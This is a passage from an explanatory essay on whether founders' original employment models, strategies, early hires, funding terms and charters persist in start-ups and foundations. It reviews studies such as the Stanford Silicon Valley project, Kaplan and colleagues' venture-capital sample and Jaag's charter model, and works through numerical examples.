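In a Stanford summary of the research, Hannan, one of the project's leaders, says that changes in how firms manage employees are "frequently made as a cost-cutting measure" (Rigoglioso, 2007). Interviews also suggested that investors sometimes pressed firms to adopt tighter controls when money was short.

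Hannan and colleagues recognized the problem and gave several replies. They looked for characteristics that predicted which firms would change their model and found only industry, revenue and age, which their analysis already included. This finding is less reassuring because they lacked good measures of financial trouble. Revenue is a poor substitute, since a young firm can have rising sales and still run out of cash, and they had no revenue figures for about a third of the months they studied.

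They also point to the earlier turnover study, in which changing the model still predicted higher turnover after controlling for layoffs, lawsuits, large losses and changes of executives. This is the strongest of the replies because the study measures trouble directly. But it concerns turnover, and the failure analysis lacks these controls.

Their remaining argument comes from the stock market. Firms that had changed their model were worth about as much as the others on the day they went public and fell behind only later. If these firms had a hidden weakness, investors should have noticed it and paid less from the start. But the same pattern would appear if investors took a year or two to discover the weakness. And evidence from firms healthy enough to go public is little help in judging whether the firms that failed were already in trouble.

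Errors in classifying the models are less likely to explain the higher risk. Random errors would put some firms that changed their model in the group that didn't, and vice versa, which would normally make the two groups look more alike. If changing the model is harmful, the true effect could be larger than the estimate.

### One valley and one boom

Skilled employees were so scarce in Silicon Valley in the late 1990s that anyone who disliked a new policy could quickly find another job. Hannan and colleagues chose the setting partly because this made employees' reactions easy to see. In a town with one large employer, the same policy might cause as much resentment but far fewer departures, and the firm might survive it.

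The study also covers the first part of the technology slump that began in March 2000, and it reports that its broad conclusions held in both boom and bust. The two periods together had 28 failures, so this check could detect only very large differences between them.

The sample excludes firms that failed before the project reached them. *The Road Taken* responds to the concern about survivorship bias by noting that the sample was far from stable. By May 1996, seven of the first 100 firms had closed or left the area, and another 14 had merged or been sold. This shows that the sampled firms still faced real risks, but not how many other firms changed their model in their second year and closed in their third. If early changes were especially dangerous, the project would underestimate how often founders' models changed.

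The project produced about ten papers in major journals, and their results fit together well, but they rely on largely the same firms and interviews, so their agreement is not replication. Researchers in Ireland repeated part of the work on personnel practices at high-tech start-ups, but they did not test whether changing a founder's employment model makes a firm more likely to fail. That finding still depends on the 28 failures in Silicon Valley. The study of American carmakers gives it some indirect support, because core changes also raised the risk of failure there, but those were changes to products and markets.

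A new study could avoid the main weaknesses by interviewing founders in the firm's first year, repeating the questions annually, and examining the firm's accounts. Researchers would then know whether money ran short before or after the model changed.

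## Founders' original business strategies

A business strategy covers what a firm sells, whom it sells to and how it hopes to beat its competitors. How often firms appear to keep their first strategy depends a great deal on how much detail researchers use to describe it. A company that began with cheap programs for dentists and now sells expensive ones to hospitals is still a software company, but almost everything else about its strategy has changed.

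### Semiconductor firms

Warren Boeker's *Strategic Change* (1989), a study of semiconductor companies, was an early attempt to find out where strategies come from and when they change. Boeker found that the characteristics of a firm's founding shaped its first strategy by helping to create an internal consensus around it. Conditions after the founding also affected how closely the firm kept to that strategy.

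A consensus can keep a strategy going without the founder. For example, a chip company founder who wants to be first with every new design might hire engineers, give them the largest budget and promote the best of them. If someone later proposes competing on price, the plan will need approval from managers who would lose by it. But a consensus can break up, for instance when its supporters leave or heavy losses discredit it, which fits Boeker's finding that later conditions mattered too.

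Kathleen Eisenhardt and Claudia Schoonhoven studied growth rather than strategy. AcaWiki's *Organizational growth* summarizes their 1990 study of 102 American semiconductor firms founded between 1978 and 1985. Of these firms, 98 took part and 92 had sales data. Firms grew faster if they had larger founding teams, if the founders had worked together before, and if the founders' industry experience was more varied. The founding team had more effect than later chief executives did, and the effects of the team and the founding environment increased over time.

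Compounding can widen the sales gap between two firms even if the better founding team's contribution to annual growth stays the same. If both firms start with sales of $1 million and one grows by 40 percent a year while the other grows by 30 percent, the first is 8 percent larger after one year and 81 percent larger after eight. A widening gap can therefore be consistent with imprinting, in which the founders' effect should hold steady or fade, as well as with path dependence, in which it can increase. Fast growth also doesn't prove that a firm kept its strategy, since a founding team may be good because it knows when to drop a bad plan.

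In *The Nature, Sources, and Consequences of Firm Differences*, Holbrook, Cohen and colleagues (2000) compared four early entrants to the semiconductor industry: Sprague Electric, Motorola, Shockley Semiconductor Laboratories and Fairchild Semiconductor. They traced the large differences in the firms' behavior and performance mainly to each firm's technological goals and activities, and to how well it integrated research with manufacturing.

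Eight of Shockley's employees left to found Fairchild in 1957, but the two firms had different strategies. Founders may copy their last employer's strategy, or they may set out to do things differently if they left in frustration.

The Stanford project on Silicon Valley start-ups lets researchers compare business strategies with founders' ideas about employing people. Among the first 100 firms, strategies and employment models fitted each other well at founding but less well later, because the employment models changed. For example, a firm might still compete on new technology but have replaced its trust in brilliant researchers with formal procedures.

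This suggests that strategies were the more durable of the two, though the evidence is indirect. The same analysis found the star and commitment models less stable than the engineering and factory models, but the later sample of 156 firms did not fully support this ranking.

### From business plan to stock market

Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009) followed 50 companies financed by venture capital in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?*, where the jockey is the management and the horse is the business. For each company, they read an early business plan, its IPO filings, and an annual report from about three years later.

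The median company was 23 months old when it wrote its business plan, and had 22 employees and no revenue. It went public 34 months later. By the time of the annual report, it had grown to 432 employees and $69.1 million in revenue.

Kaplan and colleagues counted a firm as changing its line of business if it markedly changed its products or services, or sold to a completely different set of customers. Only one of the 50 firms did, giving up a new computing platform for an operating system. Among the 32 firms with an annual report, 53 percent had broadened their business since the plan, 34 percent had kept it about the same and 13 percent had narrowed it. All the firms that narrowed were in biotechnology, where a company may start with a method for finding drugs and later concentrate on the few that seem to work.

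The people running these companies changed much more:

| | Business plan | Going public | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A founder is chief executive | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| Same chief executive as in the business plan | | 72% | 44% |
| Other top four executives who remain from the business plan | | 54% | 26% |
| Firm names its people's expertise as an advantage | 46% | 16% | 16% |
| Firm has patents or important physical assets | 56% | 78% | 84% |

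(A few firms had no chief executive when they wrote the plan. Among those that did, 48 percent still had the same one at the annual report.)

This is good evidence for one part of the imprinting thesis, that a founding feature can outlast the founder. Employment models were much less durable. In the Stanford project, fewer than a quarter of the firms with a non-founder chief executive had kept all of the founder's blueprint for managing people.

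Patents and equipment may help explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues found that firms with more assets they could sell or transfer when they wrote their business plans later replaced more of their managers. A new chief executive at a company with patents on live-virus vaccines can change the hiring rules in a month but can't use the patents to make anything else. At Zeiss, long-serving opticians and engineers passed on the founders' methods, whereas companies with such patents or equipment could keep their line of business even when most of the senior people left.

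Kaplan and colleagues conclude that investors who have to choose should put slightly more weight on the business than on the managers, because it is easier to replace managers than to rescue a bad idea. However, the Chicago Booth Review's *Should the ‘Jockey’ Come Before the ‘Horse’?* (2025) describes research suggesting that venture capitalists give founding teams too much weight. In that research, Young Soo Jang and Kaplan studied internal decisions at an American venture capital firm between 2015 and 2021.

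Classifying businesses involves judgment, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge. One company planned an internet payment system with its own "incentive currency" and went public as a direct marketing and advertising business that rewarded consumers with cash. The researchers recorded this as broadening. Another dropped chemical analysis instruments from its description and kept only contract research and development, which they recorded as no change. A stricter reader might count both as changes, which would raise the total from one firm in 50 to three. However, the researchers' classification matched the descriptions in an independent directory of technology companies for all 22 firms the directory covered.

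### Start-ups that never go public

A bigger reason for caution is that every company in the sample went public. A firm with a good first idea has little reason to change it and a fair chance of going public, while a firm with a bad one may change course or fail, and either way is less likely to enter the sample. The successful firms may therefore have kept their strategies because their first ideas were good, so their stability does not show that a struggling firm should stick to its plan.

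Kaplan and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on all nonfinancial start-ups that went public in the United States in 2004, with or without venture capital, and found that 7.5 percent had changed their line of business. This is compatible with the first result, because one change among the 50 firms in the first sample could easily arise from a true rate of up to about 10 percent. But like the first sample, the second leaves out firms that failed, were sold to a competitor or stayed private.

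It is possible to work out how much this could matter. Among companies that go public, the ratio of changers to keepers equals the ratio among all start-ups multiplied by the changers' relative chance of going public. If one firm in 50 changed, the observed ratio is 1 to 49. If changers were only a tenth as likely to go public, the ratio among all start-ups was 10 to 49, so 17 percent of them changed:

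| Changers' chance of going public, compared with keepers' | True share of changers if 2% of public firms changed | True share of changers if 7.5% of public firms changed |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2% | 7.5% |
| A quarter | 8% | 24% |
| A tenth | 17% | 45% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Kaplan and colleagues doubt that studying failed start-ups would change their advice to investors, partly because of the widespread belief that firms often change their line of business. But if that belief is correct, the 2 percent figure greatly understates how often start-ups in general abandon their founders' strategies.

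The study also begins some time after the founding. Only 20 of the 50 business plans date from before or during the firm's first round of venture capital, so many companies could have tried and dropped another idea before their plan was written. The 2004 sample gives this some support, since the few firms that changed their line of business did so a median of seven years before going public, when they were presumably still small. Kaplan and colleagues also mention Amar Bhidé's study of 100 of the fastest-growing companies in the United States. Many of their founders had planned little before starting, which is partly why they later adjusted their original concepts.

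### How firms decide to change course

Entrepreneurs call a change of strategic direction a "pivot". Researchers disagree about whether the word means a single radical break or the result of many smaller steps. Kirtley and O'Mahony (2023), in *What is a pivot?*, support the second view. They followed seven young firms developing energy and clean technology, and examined 93 decisions in which a firm could have changed its strategy.

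Kirtley and O'Mahony describe strategic change as the exception among the firms they studied. The firms changed strategy only after they received new information that conflicted with their beliefs or added to them. For example, a battery company might have planned to sell to carmakers, then learned that they would need five years to test its product. Even then, the firms seldom replaced a whole strategy at once. They added or dropped one element at a time, and a pivot emerged as these decisions accumulated and the firm moved its money and attention elsewhere.

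Strategy changes can be rare at each decision and still common among firms. The seven firms faced about 13 of these decisions each. If a firm had a one in ten chance of changing something at each decision, independently of the others, it would have only a 25 percent chance of keeping its strategy intact through all 13, so someone who came back after three years would probably see a change.

The gradual pattern also resembles local search, except that a start-up with investors' money can afford a step that loses money for a while. Taking on a second type of customer while still serving the first may make such a step easier still, because the firm can find out whether the new business works before it gives up the old one. This may be one reason so many of the companies in the stock-market study broadened their business and so few replaced it.

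Kirtley and O'Mahony found that conflicting or additional information came before changes in strategy, but firms may also have received such information many times without changing. The finding therefore does not show that founders usually change course when the evidence turns against them. To judge how responsive founders are, researchers would also have to count the times such information had no effect. For example, the air taxi founders who saw themselves as revolutionaries received plenty of bad news but kept their original concepts.

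Firms also pivot for different reasons. *More Than One Way to Pivot* (Allen, Combs and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes opportunity pivots from survival pivots. A firm that has found a more promising market and a firm that is about to run out of money may make the same change, but their prospects are very different. A simple comparison of firms that pivoted with firms that did not would mix the two kinds of pivot, so any apparent harm from pivoting might come from earlier trouble. The Stanford evidence on employment models has the same limitation.

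### Teaching founders to test their strategies

Experiments avoid this problem by assigning founders to the treatment at random. Arnaldo Camuffo, Alfonso Gambardella and others ran four randomized trials in which they taught some founders to treat their strategy as a hypothesis. The first, reported in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, involved 116 Italian start-ups, all of which received ten training sessions. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined it with three later trials, for a total of 759 firms.

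Each trial had two groups of roughly equal size. Both attended the same number of sessions, learned the same business tools and practiced the same ways of collecting evidence, including interviews, surveys and experiments. Each instructor taught both kinds of class. Only founders in the treatment group had to write down a theory of why their business would work, derive predictions from it, test them and revise their beliefs. Founders in the control group could use the tools however they liked.

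One founder in the treatment group sold consumer electronics. He theorized that customers know little about technology and only want to solve a particular problem. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and others simply as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards came to make up a third of his business.

Research assistants telephoned the firms about every four weeks for up to 16 months, or nine months in London. They recorded a radical pivot when a firm made a major change to its customer segment or to what it offered customers (its value proposition). Across both groups, 59 percent of firms never made such a change, 24 percent made one, 11 percent made two and 6 percent made three or more, including one firm that made nine.

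About 41 percent of the firms in these trials changed a central part of their strategy within 16 months, compared with 2 percent of the companies that Kaplan and colleagues followed for several years. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because monthly calls pick up changes that a firm later reverses, and a firm can make a major change in what it offers without entering a new line of business. Selection explains some of it too. But the trials also observed many firms earlier, before they had earned any revenue. The two results are consistent if strategies change easily at first and settle after a year or two. The sensitive period for strategy would then extend beyond the founding.

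Valentine (2024), in *The Theory-Based View and Strategic Pivots*, assumes that entrepreneurs rarely end up implementing their original solution. Their line of business can still stay the same, since a firm can try many solutions to the same customer's problem.

The clearest effect of the training was on closure. Founders in the treatment group were 9.8 percentage points more likely to give up their project, which corresponds to a rise from about 29 to 39 percent. They also closed about 2.7 weeks earlier. The effect on the number of pivots was much less consistent:

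| Trial | Firms | Effect on closure (percentage points) | Effect on radical pivots per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 | +0.26 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 | +0.01 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 | −0.47 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 | −0.04 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 | −0.05 |

All four closure estimates are positive, and those for Milan in 2017 and London are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The effect on the number of pivots was significant only in the first trial.

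Camuffo and colleagues found that the training made firms 8.3 percentage points more likely to make a single radical pivot and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. It had no clear effect on the chance of pivoting exactly twice or never. They describe this as more focused pivoting, in which founders with a theory need fewer attempts to find a better idea.

Camuffo and colleagues explain the results with a decision rule. A founder carries on if the current idea's chance of success is above some threshold. If it is below, the founder pivots if the next idea looks good enough and closes the project if it does not. For example, a founder with a threshold of 30 percent carries on if they give the current idea a 35 percent chance and expect the next one to have 32 percent. If training makes the founder more demanding and raises the threshold to 40 percent, neither idea is good enough and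 the project closes. If the training also helps the founder find a next idea with a 45 percent chance, the founder pivots. Because closures rose so much, the researchers think the extra doubt had more influence than the better search.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after seeing the results. The first trial had suggested that training leads to more pivots. An earlier draft of the four-trial study, also called *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported that it leads to fewer. The published version reports more firms with one pivot and fewer with many. Firms that close early also have less time for a third pivot, so closures may explain part of the drop in repeated pivots. The pattern needs a test on new firms, ideally by researchers who did not run the original trials. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists the first trial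 as successfully replicated, but the only replication it lists is the 2024 study, by an overlapping team. The label "successful" fits the closure result but overstates how well the result on the number of pivots replicated.

More closures would be a bad result if the training led founders to give up on good businesses. It is somewhat reassuring that firms in the treatment group had about €7,000 more revenue on average during the trials. However, many firms had no revenue and one had almost €1.5 million. If that firm was in the treatment group, it added about €3,900 to the group's average, more than half of the difference. No trial can measure what the abandoned projects would have earned.

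The founders had also volunteered for a free management course, so they were probably more open to advice than most founders. Even so, the training raised their average score for how scientifically they made decisions by only 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 5. Founders who are certain of their original strategy may never apply for such a course, so the trials cannot show whether it would change their minds.

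## First hires, funding terms and charters

Founders who want to change strategy need colleagues who can carry out the new plan and, usually, the consent of whoever controls the money. Both depend partly on choices made in the first year or two. An engineer hired in the first month may go on to recruit half the company, and an investor who gains a board seat in an early financing round may later vote on whether the founder keeps the job.

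### The first person in each job

Diane Burton, one of the researchers on the Stanford project, and Christine Beckman argued in 2007 that the first person to hold a job creates a "position imprint", a local understanding of what the job involves that remains after they leave. Suppose a software start-up's first head of marketing is a programmer who writes the product manuals, spends little on advertising and meets the engineers every morning. Colleagues come to expect the same of anyone who runs marketing. A successor with ten years in advertising would have the usual background for a head of marketing, but not for the work these colleagues expect.

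Burton and Beckman found that when the first person in a job had an unusual background for it, all successors tended to leave sooner. Successors stayed longest if their background was both typical of the job and similar to the first holder's. Those who resembled the first holder were less likely to leave even when their background was unusual for the job. In the example, a second programmer would probably outlast the advertising executive.

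Turnover was high in jobs whose first holder had an unusual background for the role. This matters for changes of strategy because the successor with conventional training is often the one hired to bring in a new approach. But a firm that puts a programmer in charge of marketing may be short of money, which would drive out any successor and could explain the high turnover. A shortage of money does not so easily explain why people who resembled the first holder stayed longer.

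Beckman and Burton (2008), in *Founding the Future*, followed executive teams from founding to initial public offering and compared two views of how they develop. The life-cycle view is that a firm acquires managers as it needs them, so a team of three engineers will hire a finance director when the firm has grown enough to need one. The path-dependent view is that the founding team limits which managers the firm can get later. The founders' previous experience helped predict the later team, which supported the path-dependent view.

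Managers' experience had more influence than their job titles. In *Bringing organizational demography back in*, a later review of their research on 170 high-technology firms, Beckman and Burton report that broadly experienced managers could build a full set of executive jobs around themselves, but firms that filled specialized jobs with people who lacked the relevant experience were less likely ever to attract experienced managers. Making an inexperienced friend the finance director may therefore be worse than leaving the post empty, perhaps because good candidates judge a firm by its existing executives. These findings come from the same group of Silicon Valley firms as the research on employment models, so they are not independent support for it.

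### Attraction, selection and attrition

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed a more general explanation in 1987. People apply to organizations that seem to suit them, organizations choose applicants who seem to fit, and employees who fit badly tend to leave. Because founders set the first goals and choose their first colleagues, the workforce can come to resemble them even if nobody's views change.

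Fairly modest preferences are enough to produce a workforce that mostly shares the founder's view of how to do the work. Suppose half of all qualified people share that view, and they are twice as likely as the others to apply and twice as likely to be hired if they do. Four out of five new employees will then share it. If 10 percent of these employees leave each year, compared with 20 percent of the others, they will make up about 88 percent of those who remain after five years.

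A leader who changes course has few employees who prefer the new direction and many who joined because of the old one. Some of those who joined for the old direction will leave, as Baron and colleagues found in start-ups that changed their employment models.

Founders also affect who stays. In *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, Kim and Kim (2026) used American census records to study start-ups whose founders died early. Employee turnover rose after the founders died, especially in older and larger firms and among employees who had worked with the founder longer. Kim and Kim suggest that employees and founders grow better suited to each other over time. The pattern could also arise because employees who suited the founder from the start stayed longest. Either way, when a founder leaves, the firm also loses some of the people most likely to carry on the founder's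 methods.

### Early deaths as a natural experiment

Comparing firms by the quality of their first hires cannot show how much those people contributed, because a firm that attracts excellent early employees may also have a better product. An unexpected death, however, removes someone for reasons usually unrelated to the firm. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) found about 25,000 American start-ups that had lost a member of their first-year team this way. The person had to be 60 or younger and still working at the firm, and the main analysis covers deaths in the firm's first six years.

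Choi and colleagues paired each of these firms with a similar one that had no such death. Paired firms had the same founding year, industry, state and legal form, and were similar in the number and average age of original team members still at work. Employment and revenue had followed similar trends in the two groups before the deaths.

The researchers could not see whose idea the business was, so they defined founders by pay. In a corporation, founders were people on the payroll from the first quarter who were among the three highest earners in the first year. In a business with a single legal owner, they were the owner and the two highest-paid employees. Everyone else who worked there in the first year counted as an early joiner.

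An early joiner's death reduced employment and revenue by about 6 percent over the following five years, and the firms had not caught up after ten years. A founder's death reduced employment by about 25 percent and revenue by 29 percent. Much of the difference came from closures, which became far more likely in the year after a founder's death but hardly more likely after an early joiner's. Among firms that survived, employment fell by 6.9 percent after a founder's death and 3.5 percent after an early joiner's.

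A 6 percent fall equals one job in a firm of 17 people, but the result seems to reflect more than an unfilled vacancy. When someone who had joined in the second year died, the effect was temporary and had become statistically insignificant by the fifth year, so firms could evidently replace these later employees. The contrast supports the idea of a short sensitive period, although second-year employees may also have held less important jobs.

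Choi and colleagues think grief is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the damage lasted ten years and was greater when the person who died had earned more before joining. They attribute the loss to "organization capital", meaning the routines, relationships and unwritten knowledge that distinguish one firm from another. In line with this explanation, an early joiner's death did about twice as much damage in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where relationships with particular customers matter more. It also did more damage in small teams.

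These results are mixed evidence for imprinting. They show that the first employees matter for years, but an imprint has to survive the loss of the people who carry it. If early joiners had passed on everything they knew, their deaths would have done little lasting harm. The damage was greater in firms aged 6 to 11, at about 10 percent. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that early joiners' routines become more integrated into the firm over time, but it could equally mean that colleagues come to rely on these people and don't learn to manage without them. The study measures size and survival, so it cannot show whether the firms kept their original strategies.

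### Whether founders help or prevent change

The same method can test whether founders stand in the way of change. In *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim found that American start-ups became less likely to change after a founder died, especially if the death came during a recession. Change here means moving into another industry or location, according to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*. Kim and Kim attribute the decline to founders' unusual ability to bring together the people and money that a large change requires.

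This seems to contradict earlier research. Haveman and Khaire (2004) cite several studies in which strategy often changed after founders left, partly because their successors usually came from outside. In the Stanford project, too, firms that had hired an outside chief executive were about twice as likely as others to have dropped the founder's employment model.

The two sets of findings concern different events. A firm whose founder dies loses its leader without having decided to do anything new. A board that replaces a founder often wants a change and chooses someone to carry it out. Losing the founder may by itself make a firm more rigid, but a new leader with the board's support can make it less rigid.

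A firm can therefore keep its original strategy because the founder is gone. This would look like an imprint even if nobody is loyal to the founder's ideas. But the result does not apply to every founder. Rice Business reports that those with experience in the original industry may resist change.

### Votes, board seats and restricted money

The power to change a start-up's leader or strategy usually shifts over time. Ewens and Malenko find in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* that founders control the typical board of a new venture-backed firm. After the second round of financing, an independent director holds the tie-breaking vote on the median board. Investors take control at later stages.

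Ownership shifts even earlier. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020), in *The Evolution of CEO Compensation in Venture Capital Backed Startups*, used surveys of technology firms from 2015 and 2017. By the first financing round, the average chief executive held less than 40 percent of the shares, although other founders often held some of the rest. Founders made up 96 percent of chief executives in firms without revenue and 83 percent in firms with revenue of up to $10 million. Ewens and colleagues argue that founders become easier to replace once the firm has a tangible product, because the idea then depends less on the person who had it.

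Each new round of financing reduces the founders' stake. If they start with all the shares and each round gives new investors 20 percent of the company, the founders own 80 percent after one round, 51 percent after three and 41 percent after four. With one vote per share, they lose their majority in the fourth round.

Dual-class shares can prevent this by giving the founders' shares more votes than other people's. If the founders' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, founders with 41 percent of the shares have 87 percent of the votes. They keep a majority until their holding falls to about 9 percent of the shares. Outside shareholders may own most of the business and still be unable to replace the founders or reject their strategy.

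*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compares American dual-class companies with similar companies that have one vote per share. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly on average when they went public, but this premium disappeared over the following years. Founder control may be most valuable while the founder's original insight is still new. Alternatively, investors may allow extra votes mainly to founders with unusually promising plans, in which case the premium could fade as the plans age, whatever the voting rules. To limit the risk that founder control outlasts its usefulness, some companies adopt a sunset clause, which converts the shares with extra votes into ordinary ones after a set number of years.

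Donors to a charity can restrict their gifts to a stated purpose. The charity then generally needs the donor's agreement or a court's approval to spend the money on anything else, so its board may be free to choose a new strategy but unable to pay for it.

Suppose a research charity has $10 million, of which $7 million is restricted to one method. That method produces 1 unit of output per $1 million, and a new method produces 1.5. The charity produces 10 units if it changes nothing and would produce 15 if it could move all the money to the new method. If it gives up the old method and returns the grant, it produces only 4.5. Its best option is to spend the restricted money on the old method and the rest on the new one, which produces 11.5.

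If a grant can be spent only on the founder's program, a charity's board has reason to continue that program for as long as the grant lasts, even if it considers the method inferior. From outside, this can look like attachment to the founder's ideas. Researchers can distinguish the two by checking whether the charity continues the program with unrestricted money after the grant ends. If it does, the grant's terms no longer explain its choice.

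### Replacing the founder

Investors who gain control of a firm can replace its founder. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, examined 11,929 venture-backed American firms founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15 percent replaced at least one founder in an executive role, and almost 40 percent of the replaced founders appear to have stayed with the firm in another position.

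Firms that replaced a founder were less likely to go public or be sold at an attractive price. Boards may be more likely to replace founders when the business is already failing, so this does not show that replacement harms a firm.

Ewens and Marx looked for something that affected a founder's chance of being replaced but was unrelated to the firm's prospects. They used legal changes in fourteen states that made non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to work for a competitor, easier or harder to enforce. When these agreements are hard to enforce, experienced executives can move more freely, so a board can more easily find a successor. As expected, firms replaced founders more often where enforcement had weakened.

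To see roughly how the calculation works, suppose 1,000 start-ups are in states that weakened enforcement and 1,000 similar ones are in states that did not. The first group replaces 200 founders and has 120 successful sales or stock-market listings, while the second replaces 150 founders and has 100 successes. Weaker enforcement has led to 50 more replacements and 20 more successes. If it affects success only through replacement, each additional replacement raises the chance of success by 20/50, or 40 percentage points.

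The actual estimates also changed sign. The *Internet Appendix of “Founder Replacement and Startup Performance”* includes a version of the analysis without controls for permanent differences between states. There, a simple comparison associated replacement with a 6.3 percentage point lower chance of success, while the method based on the law gave a 42 point higher chance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 11 to 73 points. The direction of the second estimate is fairly clear, but its size is very uncertain.

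The method is valid only if non-compete laws affect a start-up's success solely through the replacement of founders. This is questionable, because the same laws affect whether the firm can hire engineers and whether its employees can join competitors. Ewens and Marx checked whether changes in the law were related to the total number of sales and listings in each state, and found no clear relationship. But their estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 31 percent to a rise of about 27 percent, so it can't rule out a substantial direct effect.

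The result also applies only to firms whose decision to replace the founder depended on whether a suitable successor was available. It provides little evidence about firms that would have replaced their founder, or kept them, under any law. Replacement seemed to help more when the founder left the company altogether, which suggests that a founder who stays may make it harder for the successor to change things.

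Evidence from other countries is less favorable. Chen and Thompson (2015), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, found that among 4,172 Danish start-ups, those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors grew considerably faster. They argue that the worst and best performers are both especially likely to replace their founders, which would explain both results. Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, used a British policy that improved managers' outside opportunities in certain areas to study what happens when they leave. The departure of senior managers had a significant negative effect on young firms.

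Wang's results and Ewens and Marx's may both be right. Managers who leave for a better opportunity choose a time that suits them, and the firm may have no successor ready. Ewens and Marx study American cases in which the law made good successors easier to find. Deliberate replacement differs from early death in much the same way, so a founder can be valuable to a firm and still be worth replacing when a better-suited executive is available.

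These studies measure business success, and investors can replace a founder without changing the strategy. Most of the venture-backed companies that Kaplan and colleagues followed replaced many of their executives but kept their line of business. Control over the founder's job lets investors change the strategy, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### When a charter should bind later boards

The problem of control is different for a foundation, because it has no owners who can vote to change its direction. Its founder can write a charter that requires it to continue indefinitely or close on a set date, or one that lets later boards decide. *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (Jaag, 2026) uses a mathematical model to find when each rule does the most good.

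The model starts with a case in which later board members want what the founder wanted and nobody behaves differently because of the charter. Binding the board never helps in this case. For example, a board that is free to choose continues if another period of work would be worth 5, but closes the foundation and gets 0 if it would be worth −2. A board that must continue gets either 5 or −2, so it never does better than the free board.

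A binding rule can help only if it changes what somebody does. Jaag first considers an early manager who builds the foundation's expertise, procedures and relationships, which lose their value if the foundation closes. The manager's effort, e, costs ce²/2 and adds ηe to the foundation's social value if it continues. The manager receives a fraction α of that benefit, perhaps as a better professional reputation. No contract can enforce this effort, and the later board cannot observe it.

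Conditions later turn out to be good with probability p. The foundation's work, before counting the manager's contribution, is then worth z_H, which is positive. In bad conditions it is worth z_L, which is negative, and a free board would close the foundation. The manager chooses the effort with the highest personal payoff:

Effort under a perpetual charter = αη/c

Effort when the board may close the foundation = pαη/c

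The second is smaller because the manager may lose the benefit of the work. The perpetual charter encourages more effort but forces the foundation to operate in bad conditions. Subtracting the value under a free board from the value under a perpetual charter gives:

Gain from perpetuity = (1 − p)[z_L + (1 + p)(α − α²/2)η²/c]

Suppose good conditions have a probability of 0.8, z_H is 3 and z_L is −2.2. Let η be 2, α be 0.5 and c be 1:

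| | Perpetual charter | Board free to close |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's effort | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Value in good conditions, before the cost of effort | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Value in bad conditions, before the cost of effort | −0.2 | 0 (it closes) |
| Cost of effort | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Expected value after the cost of effort | 3.46 | 3.36 |

In bad conditions, even a board that shared all the founder's goals would prefer to close the organization. The founder still does slightly better by forbidding closure, because the promise of continuity encourages the manager to work harder from the start.

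The perpetual charter loses its advantage if z_L is −3 instead of −2.2, because it is then worth 3.30, less than the free board. The advantage also depends on the board being unable to see the manager's effort. If the board could see it, the manager in this example would raise the effort to 1.1, just enough to make staying open worthwhile in bad conditions. The free board would then be worth about 3.56, more than the perpetual charter. Jaag proves that perpetuity can still be better when effort is visible, but only in narrower circumstances, such as when good conditions are very likely and the manager receives a small share of the benefit.

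The case for an end date is that board members may keep a foundation open after it has stopped being useful because they enjoy the prestige, pay or influence that comes with running it. If they value these things enough, a board that is free to close the foundation will keep it open indefinitely, as if the charter were perpetual.

Suppose the foundation's work is worth 3 in its first decade, 1 in its second, −1 in its third and −3 in every later decade, before adding the benefit of early effort. That benefit halves each decade, and value counts for 10 percent less with each decade of delay. The other figures are the same as before. The total value then depends on when the foundation closes:

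| Closing date | Total value |
|---|---|
| After one decade | 4.5 |
| After two decades | 7.1 |
| After three decades | 7.2 |
| After four decades | 5.5 |
| Never | −13.8 |

The best closing date is after the third decade, even though the work in that decade does slightly more harm than good. The longer horizon encourages enough extra effort at the beginning to outweigh that harm. A board that shared the founder's goals would close after two decades and do almost as well. The end date is valuable mainly as protection against a board that would never close.

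Unlike real founders, the founder in this part of the model knows from the start how useful the foundation will be in each decade. An end date that seems sensible to a real founder in 1990 may force the foundation to close in 2020, just as its work becomes urgent. Jaag notes that better information about future conditions makes a free board more valuable, as long as it doesn't also change how people invest or govern. The main mathematical result is that each of the three rules is best under some conditions, but it doesn't indicate how common those conditions are among real foundations.

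A foundation with a perpetual charter must still close if its money runs out. The law may also prevent a board from closing a foundation even when the charter has no rule about its lifespan.

### Binding the purpose without binding the method

Jaag's model is about whether an organization continues, but the same reasoning applies to what the organization does. Someone who leaves money for research on a rare disease cannot object if a later board prefers a more fashionable cause. A donor who expects this may give less or give elsewhere. A binding purpose can therefore attract money that a freer organization would never receive, as well as keep a later board to the founder's aims.

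Binding terms can reassure employees in the same way. Ernst Abbe's statute at Zeiss gave workers an enforceable right to a pension, which was worth more to a young optician than a promise the next manager could withdraw. Employees also have more reason to spend years learning a specialized skill if they expect the organization to keep needing it.

But a promise should last as long as people need it to. Jaag points out that if a grant contract covers the period in which the recipient's investment pays off, the foundation's permanence gives the recipient no further assurance. If the contract is shorter, the foundation's survival keeps renewal possible but does not guarantee it. Jaag also suggests that a permanent institution could give its more uncertain activities time-limited mandates. Supporters would know that the institution will last, but each program would end unless the board had a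 reason to renew it.

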